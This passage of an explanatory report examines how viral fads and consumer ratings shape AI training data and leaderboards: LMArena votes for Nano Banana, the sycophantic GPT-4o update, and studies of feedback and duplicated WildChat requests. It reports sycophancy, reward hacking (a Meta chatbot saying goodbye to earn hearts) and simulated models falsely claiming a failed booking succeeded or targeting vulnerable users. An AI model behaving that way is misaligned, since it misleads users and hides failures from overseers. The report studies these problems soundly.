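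This also makes copied requests a weak measure of demand. Requests for vintage portraits from 10,000 people would be reasonable evidence of a common wish if each person had thought of the idea independently, but if they all copied one post, the requests are mainly evidence that the post was popular. Google may also have created some of the demand by suggesting prompts, which would then appear in its own usage statistics.

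Still, a company shouldn't dismiss the requests as a passing craze. Indians were asking ChatGPT for retro Bollywood portraits again in September 2026.

Users' feedback was as concentrated as their requests, because anyone who gave it during the fad was rating the same kind of portrait. In the same post, Google asked Indians to rate their pictures with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and said it would use the ratings to improve safety and the overall experience.

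Google can identify the pictures that people then posted online more easily than most AI-generated images, because each one carries a visible watermark and an invisible one called SynthID. In September 2025, only selected experts and testers could use Google's tool for checking where an image came from, according to unwire.hk. Google was therefore better placed than its rivals to keep Gemini portraits out of images collected from the web.

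### The new rule on uploads

Two weeks before the launch, Google had announced a change to how it used people's photographs. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* said the company would rename its activity setting "Keep Activity" and, when the setting was on, use "a sample of your future uploads" to improve its services. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Temporary Chat' and 'personal context'* reported the announcement on August 13. heise online's *Google AI Gemini now automatically remembers past chatbot conversations* gave September 2 as the starting date and interpreted the change to mean that Google would use uploads to train AI, which Google's current privacy notice confirms.

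| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 13 | Google announces the change on uploads |
| August 26 | Google releases Nano Banana |
| September 2 | The change takes effect |
| September 4 | Over 200 million images; over 10 million new users |
| September 9 | 23 million new users |
| September 12 | Well over 500 million images |
| September 13 | Indian downloads reach 414,000 in a day |

Up to 300 million of the first 500 million images, and the whole Indian peak, date from after September 4, when the new rule was already in force. The number of photographs Google took from this period is unknown, because some images started from text alone, some users had the setting off, and Google doesn't say how large its sample is. But a small fraction would have been enough for a big dataset, since one percent of 100 million uploads is a million photographs.

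Google announced the change before it released the model and before anyone in Thailand had made a figurine, so the dates don't show that it changed the rule to collect data from the fad. Google must have known that an image editor was coming, and any company about to release one has reason to settle its rules on photographs. But the change covered uploaded files of every kind, and Google could hardly have planned which influencer would start a craze, or when.

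A better criticism is that Google began using people's uploads unless they objected, though those who had already switched the old setting off stayed opted out. That same month, it introduced a separate control for audio, video and screens that people share in live conversations with Gemini, and left that one off by default. Google therefore needs a woman to opt in before it uses video of her face from a live chat to improve its services, but not before it uses a selfie she uploads for a sari portrait.

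### Five million votes on LMArena

Before releasing the model, Google tested it on LMArena, a website where anyone can compare AI models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena. A visitor enters a request, adding a picture if they want one edited. Two models respond anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better response or declares a tie. Companies can enter unreleased models under made-up names, and Google used "nano-banana".

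LMArena's traffic rose tenfold in August 2025, and by early September the site had more than 3 million monthly users, according to Business Insider's *The battle of the LLMs* (2025). LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* says the mystery model "drove" over 5 million votes, including more than 2.5 million for the model itself. Earlier that year, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* had reported just over 3 million votes in total after about two years of operation, so this one image model brought in more votes within weeks than all the site's models had in those two years.

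LMArena had an interest in making the numbers sound impressive, and some of the 5 million votes would surely have been cast without Nano Banana. It's also unclear whether the 2.5 million votes are only those for the model or all votes in comparisons that included it. Either way, if they are part of the 5 million, Nano Banana appeared in roughly half or more of those comparisons.

The voters were volunteers, and they weren't a cross-section of Gemini's users. Wei-Lin Chiang, LMArena's technology chief, told Business Insider that the site had "started from the tech community". An unreleased model appears only in anonymous comparisons, so people who had heard the rumours in August had to keep entering requests and hope that it turned up. They had reason to vote quickly, and perhaps to favour any picture that looked like the model's work. Whether many did so is unknown. On September 17 the site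 began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, though Arena didn't link this to Nano Banana.

### From votes to a ranking

LMArena gives every model a score that fits the recorded votes, using the same formula as for reward models, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Only the scale differs, with a lead of 400 points meaning odds of 10 to 1. Ranking models by how often they win would overrate those that mostly met weak opponents. The formula can also compare models that have never met. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, it predicts that A would beat C about 69 percent of the time.

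Nano Banana finished its test with a 171-point lead on the image-editing ranking, the largest in the site's history. With a lead that size, it should win about 73 percent of votes against the next-best model. With 2.5 million votes, random error would be well under one point, so luck can't explain the lead.

The mix of requests also affects a model's score, because the score is an average over whatever people asked for. Suppose a model beats its rival in 80 percent of portrait comparisons and 50 percent of all others. If portraits make up 20 percent of the votes, the model wins 56 percent overall and leads by about 42 points. If a fad raises portraits to 60 percent, it wins 68 percent and leads by about 131 points, even though neither the models nor people's tastes have changed. Nano Banana's overall score is not enough to work out how much of its lead came from such a shift.

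Arena uses reweighting to keep its scores unbiased regardless of how often it shows each model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. This accounts for which models are compared, but it doesn't make the requests resemble what people ask for in an ordinary month.

The votes are also preference data, since each one links a request to a chosen and a rejected response. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as revised in mid-2025, a company that tested an unreleased model received the model's rating and samples of up to 20 percent of the votes. If Google received the maximum share of 2.5 million votes, it got half a million comparisons. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind its public rankings from July 2025, but only some of the requests and responses, and those only with users' consent. Outsiders can therefore recalculate a ranking, but they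 can't count how many of the votes were about figurines.

### Image requests in the wrong place

The Nano Banana rush is a rare documented case of a fad affecting unrelated data. LMArena ranks models separately for different abilities, and its vision ranking covers models that answer questions about an uploaded picture in words. In late August, people began uploading photographs there and asking for new images, which the models could not produce in that part of the site. A voter who wanted a figurine got two written replies, neither of which fulfilled the request, and the vote between them still counted in the data on how well the models understand pictures.

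On September 2, LMArena announced that it had traced these requests to traffic from Nano Banana. It used a language model to identify them and excluded them when calculating the vision ranking. On September 8, it began filtering mistaken image requests out of the text ranking as well. It didn't report how many votes it removed or whether any model changed rank.

This contamination was easy to fix because requests for pictures don't belong among models that can only write. Portrait requests are legitimate in the image-editing ranking, however many there are, but Arena's later changes help with those. In January 2026 it began removing duplicate votes from its text-to-image and video rankings. In February it added separate text-to-image rankings for seven kinds of request, along with a filter for vague or poor-quality prompts. It did not extend the seven categories to image editing until July,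 eleven months after the votes that made Nano Banana famous. With portraits scored separately, a surge of them no longer obscures how a model does on other requests.

### The dispute over private tests and uneven sampling

Four months before Nano Banana, critics accused LMArena of favouring large companies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from January 2024 to April 2025 on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

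One complaint was about private testing. The researchers found 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the site between January and March 2025. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To show this, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere vision model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

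LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can pick its best result benefits from that error. The two sides disagree about how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues give two simulated figures in separate passages, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

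LMArena's figure is plausible for identical models. With 3,000 votes, the typical random error is about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 copies should score about 14 points too high, a little over twice that error. Companies normally test versions that really differ, though, and picking the best of those can raise the score by more. LMArena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps companies optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This defence depends on the voters resembling the people who will use the model, and in August 2025 a large share of voters had come to the site for one image editor.

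The paper also found that LMArena showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34 percent of comparisons in one day, while the highest rate for the small company Reka was 3.3 percent. Google received an estimated 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users prefer to see them. It also objected that the researchers had undercounted open models, which made up 40.9 percent in its own statistics, not 8.8 percent. Much of this difference is due to definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9 percent) separately from models with only public weights (29.7 percent), and the two groups total 38.6 percent.

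A model that appears more often on the site gives its company more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues point out that when a company runs its own model for the site, every request shown to that model passes through the company's systems. For Nano Banana, that would include photographs uploaded by people who weren't using Gemini, so their Gemini settings didn't apply.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of such data for text models by training versions of one model with a fixed budget and varying the proportion of LMArena data. Raising it from zero to 70 percent lifted the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not hold with human voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the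 gain, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model had learned to handle the kinds of requests made on the site and little else. A company that trained on the August votes would risk the same narrow improvement with portraits.

LMArena adopted some of the paper's proposals. Since June 2025 it has listed the models it retires, after the researchers found that 205 had largely disappeared from comparisons, though only 47 were officially retired. On September 18 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that a company had tested anonymously before release, which stays until enough new votes come in. The label came three weeks too late for Nano Banana, which joined the public ranking on the day of its release. LMArena hasn't adopted the proposals to publish every private score or to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. It still shares the results of anonymous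 tests only with the company and allows multiple variants as far as its capacity permits.

Arena has since changed its mix of requests on purpose. In March 2026 it began turning 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting the votes from them. These chats added longer and harder requests and more coding, but their votes had two biases. People favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena kept the new mix of requests and corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a response's position, for example, no longer counts towards a model's score.

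## Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Nano Banana votes affected the data behind a ranking, but ChatGPT users' ratings helped change the model itself. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes it endorsing harmful ideas.

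### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each combining many small changes that the company had tested separately. It makes these updates partly through reinforcement learning, which trains the model using several reward signals that score its replies. The signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which kind of reply the training favors when the signals conflict.

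The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what that primary signal measures or how much weight it gave the ratings.

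An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and the ratings signal scores the flattering reply two points above the honest one. If the ratings get 20 percent of the weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the ratings get 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, even though the primary signal still works as before. So if two changes each took 20 percent of the weight and favoured flattery this strongly, the honest reply would win when OpenAI tested either change alone but lose when it combined them.

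OpenAI's two accounts of the update differ on how new thumbs ratings were to its training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, describes the ratings as a routine part of training the company's models, and attributes the update's sycophancy to "too much" focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI called the ratings an additional reward signal. Both could be true if ratings had previously influenced training in some other way, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

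### How the update passed its tests

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in a live trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, though some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

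OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease about the update. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The live trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side choices and usage patterns, while the expert testers used a different standard. If training has made a model better at getting a thumbs-up, its ratings in the trial will rise even if its replies are no better.

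The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update was fully live for only about three days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

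OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when live trial results look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using ratings.

### The Ghibli wave a month earlier

The Ghibli trend began on March 25, 30 days before the rollout. One could speculate from the timing that millions of people came to ChatGPT for charming pictures of themselves and clicked thumbs-up, and that these ratings made the model more flattering a month later.

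Neither of OpenAI's accounts supports this. They don't mention the image generator or disclose whose ratings the company used, which weeks the ratings came from or whether any were for pictures.

The idea is at least possible, because ratings are so rare that a burst of activity could supply a large share of them. If users had rated one in a thousand of the 700 million images from the first week or so, they would have produced 700,000 ratings, plenty to train a reward model.

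But a thumbs-up on a portrait would teach a reward model little about how to respond to a bad business plan. For the fad to have caused the flattery, the people it brought in would probably have had to stay for ordinary conversations and rate those differently from other users, and nobody has shown that they did. There would also have been little time, since OpenAI had to train and test the update before April 24. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies anyway, so the fad isn't needed to explain the flattery.

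The GPT-4o case shows that consumer ratings can change a model's behaviour, but not that a fad caused the change. OpenAI could test whether a fad did by retraining the ratings signal without ratings from after March 25 and checking whether the model still flattered users.

### Who gives ratings

Chatbot users rarely rate replies. About 0.1 percent of messages from Meta's chatbot get the heart-shaped "Love" reaction (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). In a chat tool for software developers, users rated about 0.6 percent of replies, and 2 percent of conversations included a rating (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025). Users of a Chinese AI assistant clicked the dislike button 65 times in 40,000 sessions (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, *UXBench*, 2026).

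Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, point out that rating a reply hardly helps the user finish a task. Unhappy users mostly ask again. In the same 40,000 sessions, the researchers counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Some of those users may have been content, but a company that looks only at the dislike button probably misses most of the dissatisfaction.

The few who do rate are unusual. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe a deployed system in which only 34 percent of ratings were positive, although the corrected estimate of satisfactory replies was 83 percent. A simple formula shows how large the difference between raters and other users would have to be. If a share *q* of replies is satisfactory, and dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the positive share of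 ratings is

q / (q + k(1 − q)).

If a system satisfies five users in six (*q* = 0.83) but dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to click a rating (*k* ≈ 9.5), only 34 percent of the ratings are positive, and the system can look like a failure.

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco correct for this by grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. In tests on simulated feedback, the raw average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the best version of their method missed it by 4 to 13. But that version needed rough outside knowledge of how often users give thumbs-ups and how far thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups. Without it, the error was 22 to 33 points. A company could use topic weights to stop a portrait fad from dominating its ratings, but the weights wouldn't show what users who didn't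 rate their portraits thought of them.

Heart reactions are skewed differently. At Meta, they cluster in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly.

Praise can also come from users a company wouldn't want to please. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied comments that users typed, such as "Great job!", in conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read these requests and found users praising a model for going along with inappropriate ones. In the Chatbot Arena data, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules. In WildChat, by contrast, the praised requests were of better quality than average, so the meaning of praise depends on who uses a site and why.

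The largest study of thumbs ratings covers more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when people had already acted on Claude's advice and the chat showed signs of regret, but most people rate a reply before they can know how the advice turned out.

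Such conversations also became more common among rated conversations, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the model, its users or the raters had changed. Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people rated it for that reason and personal conversations became a larger share of the remaining ratings. In that case, the mix of rated conversations would have changed without a fad. The rated conversations also include some from people who have opted out of training, since rating a chat makes it available for training again.

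### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on training from consumer ratings, because they tested the results on real users. They trained a reward model on a million exchanges from Meta's chatbot to predict which replies would get a heart. Because hearts were so rare, the team raised the share of examples with a heart from about 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

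The team then trained three versions of the same Llama model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the best score. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. In the live trial, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
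|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The model trained hardest to earn hearts became more cheerful and got 28 percent more of them. It also started saying goodbye for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to leave one when they are about to go, so the model learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

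Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28 percent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Their results contradict this, since the version with the 28 percent gain scored 16 percent lower on helpfulness, and safety scores fell too. The milder version is better evidence for the method, but there were so few hearts that the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent.

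The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. A company choosing by hearts alone would have released the version that kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

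### Models that mislead a few users

Before either the Meta experiment or the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown in simulation that training on user feedback could produce much worse behavior (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained small models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

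In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and some gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change.

The researchers had limited success preventing this. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little. When they used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking people out of their trips.

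Nobody has shown this kind of targeting with real users. The simulated users came with short character descriptions, which made them easier to tell apart, although the result held even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. But the experiment suggests that a group of users can change how a model treats them without much effect on how it treats anyone else. If that holds for people who make portraits, their ratings might change how a model handles portraits without changing its advice on business plans, and very little of that change would show up in average scores.

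### How much to blame ratings for flattery

People seem to mark down an assistant that disagrees with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed a model to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and compared these versions with a plain one that had no such instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and in another, 198 people got feedback on their emails. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing back, the objective version was accurate 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the plain version and 9 percent for the strongly flattering one.

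The flattering versions didn't get significantly better ratings than the plain one. This suggests that ratings discourage frankness more than they encourage extra flattery, at least with a model that is already fairly agreeable. But each version had only about 50 users per study, too few to detect small differences. Meta's trial, with a million prompts per version, detected a difference of about one heart per 10,000 replies. Training can exploit effects far too small to show up in a study of 200 people.

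Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that developers and researchers blame preference data too much for sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After learning from example replies, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end of training. Training on preference data raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

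One of those tests counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) criticises such measures because they don't separate how strongly the objection pushes the model from how firmly it held its answer beforehand. Training after the first stage mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answer, so the test can be misleading about where sycophancy comes from.

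Yang and colleagues' result, if correct, is compatible with OpenAI's account. They used published training data to study how models first become sycophantic. OpenAI added live ratings to a model that may well have been sycophantic already, and those ratings weakened the signal that restrained its sycophancy.

### The case for using ratings anyway

Paid raters follow guidelines that a company wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that their priorities may not match those of the people who use the product. User ratings are also somewhat correlated with whether people come back. At Meta, a new user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7 percent lower odds. These correlations may partly reflect that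 people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to praise it and to return.

A better argument is that users notice faults that other AI models miss. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on predicting whether real users had been satisfied with a reply. All 26 overestimated how often users were satisfied, and none identified more than about 65 percent of the replies that users were dissatisfied with. A model that the team trained on user feedback identified 72 percent of them, but it recognised fewer of the satisfactory replies than most of the 26 did.

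Turning complaints into better models is harder. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained smaller models on 20,000 of the rewrites. With WildChat data, one small model scored 6.86 on a test of short questions when the rewriting model was given the complaint, and 6.38 when it wasn't. On longer and harder requests, the small model scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. It had scored 26.0 before this training, so using the complaints made it worse at these requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to guess at unspoken wishes when it should have followed detailed instructions.

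Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the usual evaluation method, an AI judge, is at fault. They had two models revise 1,000 responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed 70 percent of the responses without the complaint and 89 percent with it, while the smaller model fixed 26 percent without it and 53 percent with it. Yet when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. Liu and colleagues also used an AI judge, so they may have underestimated the value of the complaints.

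This doesn't settle the dispute, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual replies and did not train a model on them. They also used another AI model to check whether each fault had been fixed, and on the real conversations its results agreed only weakly with human checks. But their findings support using ratings and complaints to find faults, which is safer than training a model to get as many thumbs-ups as possible.

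Even then, a company has to choose which complaints to learn from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only those that would apply to anyone making the same request, which left about 48 percent. For example, they would discard a demand that a pasta recipe be vegan if the user hadn't originally asked for that. During a portrait fad, a company using the same rule would probably keep "you gave me six fingers" and discard "my hair was bigger than that".

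## What logs of chatbot conversations contain

AI companies keep their users' conversations private, so outsiders can't count how many belong to a fad. But they can read two large public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which researchers gathered by running free chatbots. Neither is likely to contain much of the portrait fads. LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023. WildChat runs until July 2025, which covers the Ghibli wave, but it consists of text transcripts, and the portraits started from uploaded photographs. Both collections do contain large numbers of near-identical requests, which show how hard it can be to tell a fad from a few busy users or a computer program.

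### Who used the free chatbots

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the website that later became LMArena. Visitors talked with 25 models between April and August 2023, and about half of the conversations were with one model, Vicuna-13B. The site was free and required no account, and people agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting its terms. Zheng and colleagues kept visitors interested with a public ranking of models, so most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions and reports that 78 percent are in English. The next most common languages are Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. The dataset doesn't record visitors' countries.

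The Allen Institute for AI, an American research nonprofit, collected the WildChat dataset by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In return, users agreed to let the institute record and release their chats. The first version, from 2024, has a million conversations with people in 192 countries. An expanded version from 2025 has 4.7 million, or 3.2 million without toxic content. Roughly half of the conversations are in English. WildChat also includes each user's country and a scrambled form of their IP address, which lets researchers link chats from the same connection. The institute acknowledges that the service mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT industry.

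Estimates of how many chatbot conversations concern coding vary widely. Zheng and colleagues sorted 100,000 English conversations from their site into 20 groups and concluded that most questions were about coding and software. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) sorted 295,000 into 150 finer groups and put only 18 percent under coding and 13 percent under content creation. For WildChat, Willison (2024) relays a Washington Post analysis of 458 random queries, in which 21 percent were creative writing and roleplay, 18 percent were homework and just 7 percent were coding. Percentages from a sample that small can easily be off by three or four points, but coding clearly wasn't the main use of WildChat.

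A small number of users can produce most of the conversations on a topic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) estimated that about 10,000 people produced WildChat's 195,271 English conversations about fiction, and that 2 percent of them accounted for more than 80 percent of the conversations. That is about 200 people with an average of over 770 conversations each. The estimate of users is rough, since one person can connect from several IP addresses and several people can share one. Still, counting each conversation as a different person would greatly overestimate how many people wanted fiction.

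### How much of the data repeats

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, two of the 20 topic groups contained many requests that used the same template, with only a few details changed. Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had submitted these requests in batches. They kept duplicates in the dataset to reflect how people really used the site.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* later found modest repetition on the same site. In 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024, roughly 75 percent of each day's prompts differed significantly from any on previous days. The repeats were mostly greetings, prompts that one user tried on several models, and common test questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry". The strawberry question is a little like a portrait fad, since many people tried the same request to see how a chatbot would respond.

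WildChat repeats itself much more, though the amount depends on the definition:

- *Identical conversations.* *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact copies from the 3.2 million conversations and lost 10 percent of them.
- *Long shared openings.* Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, counted a conversation as templated if its first 500 characters also opened at least 99 others. They found 774 templates, which together make up 39 percent of the data.
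- *Frequently repeated phrases.* The user-simulator team also filtered out conversations with common seven-word sequences. Of about a million English conversations that were new in the enlargement, only 24 percent survived.

The last filter probably overcounts duplicates, since people can use the same common phrase while asking for different things. Hicke and Tomlinson's test instead misses short prompts, however often people copy them.

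Most of the largest templates arrived in spikes after September 2024. The largest is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go, and it accounts for 200,698 conversations, or 6.3 percent of the data. Others in the top ten are requests for descriptions of films in Russian, summaries of job advertisements or French translations of recipes. People seem to have connected their own software to the free chatbot to avoid paying for OpenAI's API.

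Many of the requests in these spikes came from automated tasks, but this is clear only from reading them. On a graph of daily traffic, the spikes would be easy to mistake for a viral trend. The number of conversations rose sharply, as did the number of separate IP addresses, which would normally suggest many people. The share of conversations from returning users fell, as it would if a fad had brought in newcomers. Even after Hicke and Tomlinson removed the templated conversations, the number of apparent users remained abnormally high, so they left everything after August 2024 out of their main analysis.

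### The Midjourney requests

Only one of the ten largest templates falls outside those spikes. It is a request for the chatbot to write prompts for Midjourney, a program that makes pictures from text descriptions. Hicke and Tomlinson found it in 145,547 conversations, or 4.55 percent of the 3.2 million.

The template tells the model to act as a prompt generator for Midjourney. The user supplies a concept, and the model expands it into a detailed description that the user can paste into Midjourney. Similar instructions were circulating publicly at the time. *How To Use ChatGPT to Create Exceptional Midjourney Prompts* (I Like Kill Nerds, July 2023) offered one and explained that it had to be long because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021 and didn't cover Midjourney. Users therefore had to explain the program and give examples before asking for anything. The resulting conversations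 have the same long opening but different subjects, much like the copied sari prompts with different selfies.

*WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that draws each conversation as a dot on a map. A model converts the conversation's first message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tool reduces that list to two coordinates, so similar requests land close together. Dots from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M have different colours, and hovering over a dot shows a preview of the conversation. The Midjourney requests formed a separate cluster of WildChat dots.

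Such a map can help readers notice a pattern, but it is a poor way to measure one. It shows 1,500 conversations from each collection, so a template with a 5 percent share would appear as about 75 dots. Deng and colleagues recommend the tool for exploration, not for final figures. *Clio* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic, reports the same pattern without giving a number, saying only that a "large percentage" of WildChat conversations asked for Midjourney prompts.

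The share was probably much higher in the first version of WildChat. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports that one template appeared in 81,196 of that version's 478,498 English conversations, or 17 percent. The paper doesn't identify the template, but it was very likely the Midjourney one, because the first version ends in April 2024 and all the other templates in Hicke and Tomlinson's top ten belong to the later spikes. If so, one kind of request made up about a sixth of the English conversations in a dataset that many researchers have used as a sample of how people talk to ChatGPT.

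No published study counts the users behind these requests. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) says that a few WildChat users contributed many similar prompts, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) attributes some of the near-identical requests to image-generation bots. Both explanations fit the Midjourney template, but neither paper gives a figure for it.

The dataset includes scrambled IP addresses, which anyone could count. A handful of addresses would point to a few heavy users. Thousands would be harder to interpret, because apparently automated requests came from a great many addresses in the later spikes. The times of the requests would help, because a script working through a list of concepts can run without the breaks people take to sleep.

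Midjourney's popularity and the templates people were sharing for it are evidence that a fad produced the Midjourney requests in WildChat, but a fad that big should be similarly visible in other chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from the middle of 2023, when such templates were circulating, and image prompts there are only one of ten topics under content creation. *Clio* also contrasts the Midjourney requests in WildChat with the top tasks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. These comparisons are imperfect because someone who wanted a good Midjourney prompt in 2023 had reason to prefer a GPT model to Vicuna, and *Clio* is from late 2024.

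Most likely, many people did ask chatbots for Midjourney prompts, and a few heavy users or bots inflated the number of requests on a service that was free and required no account. If so, the size of the cluster mainly reflects how the institute gathered the data.

### What teams that trained on WildChat did about it

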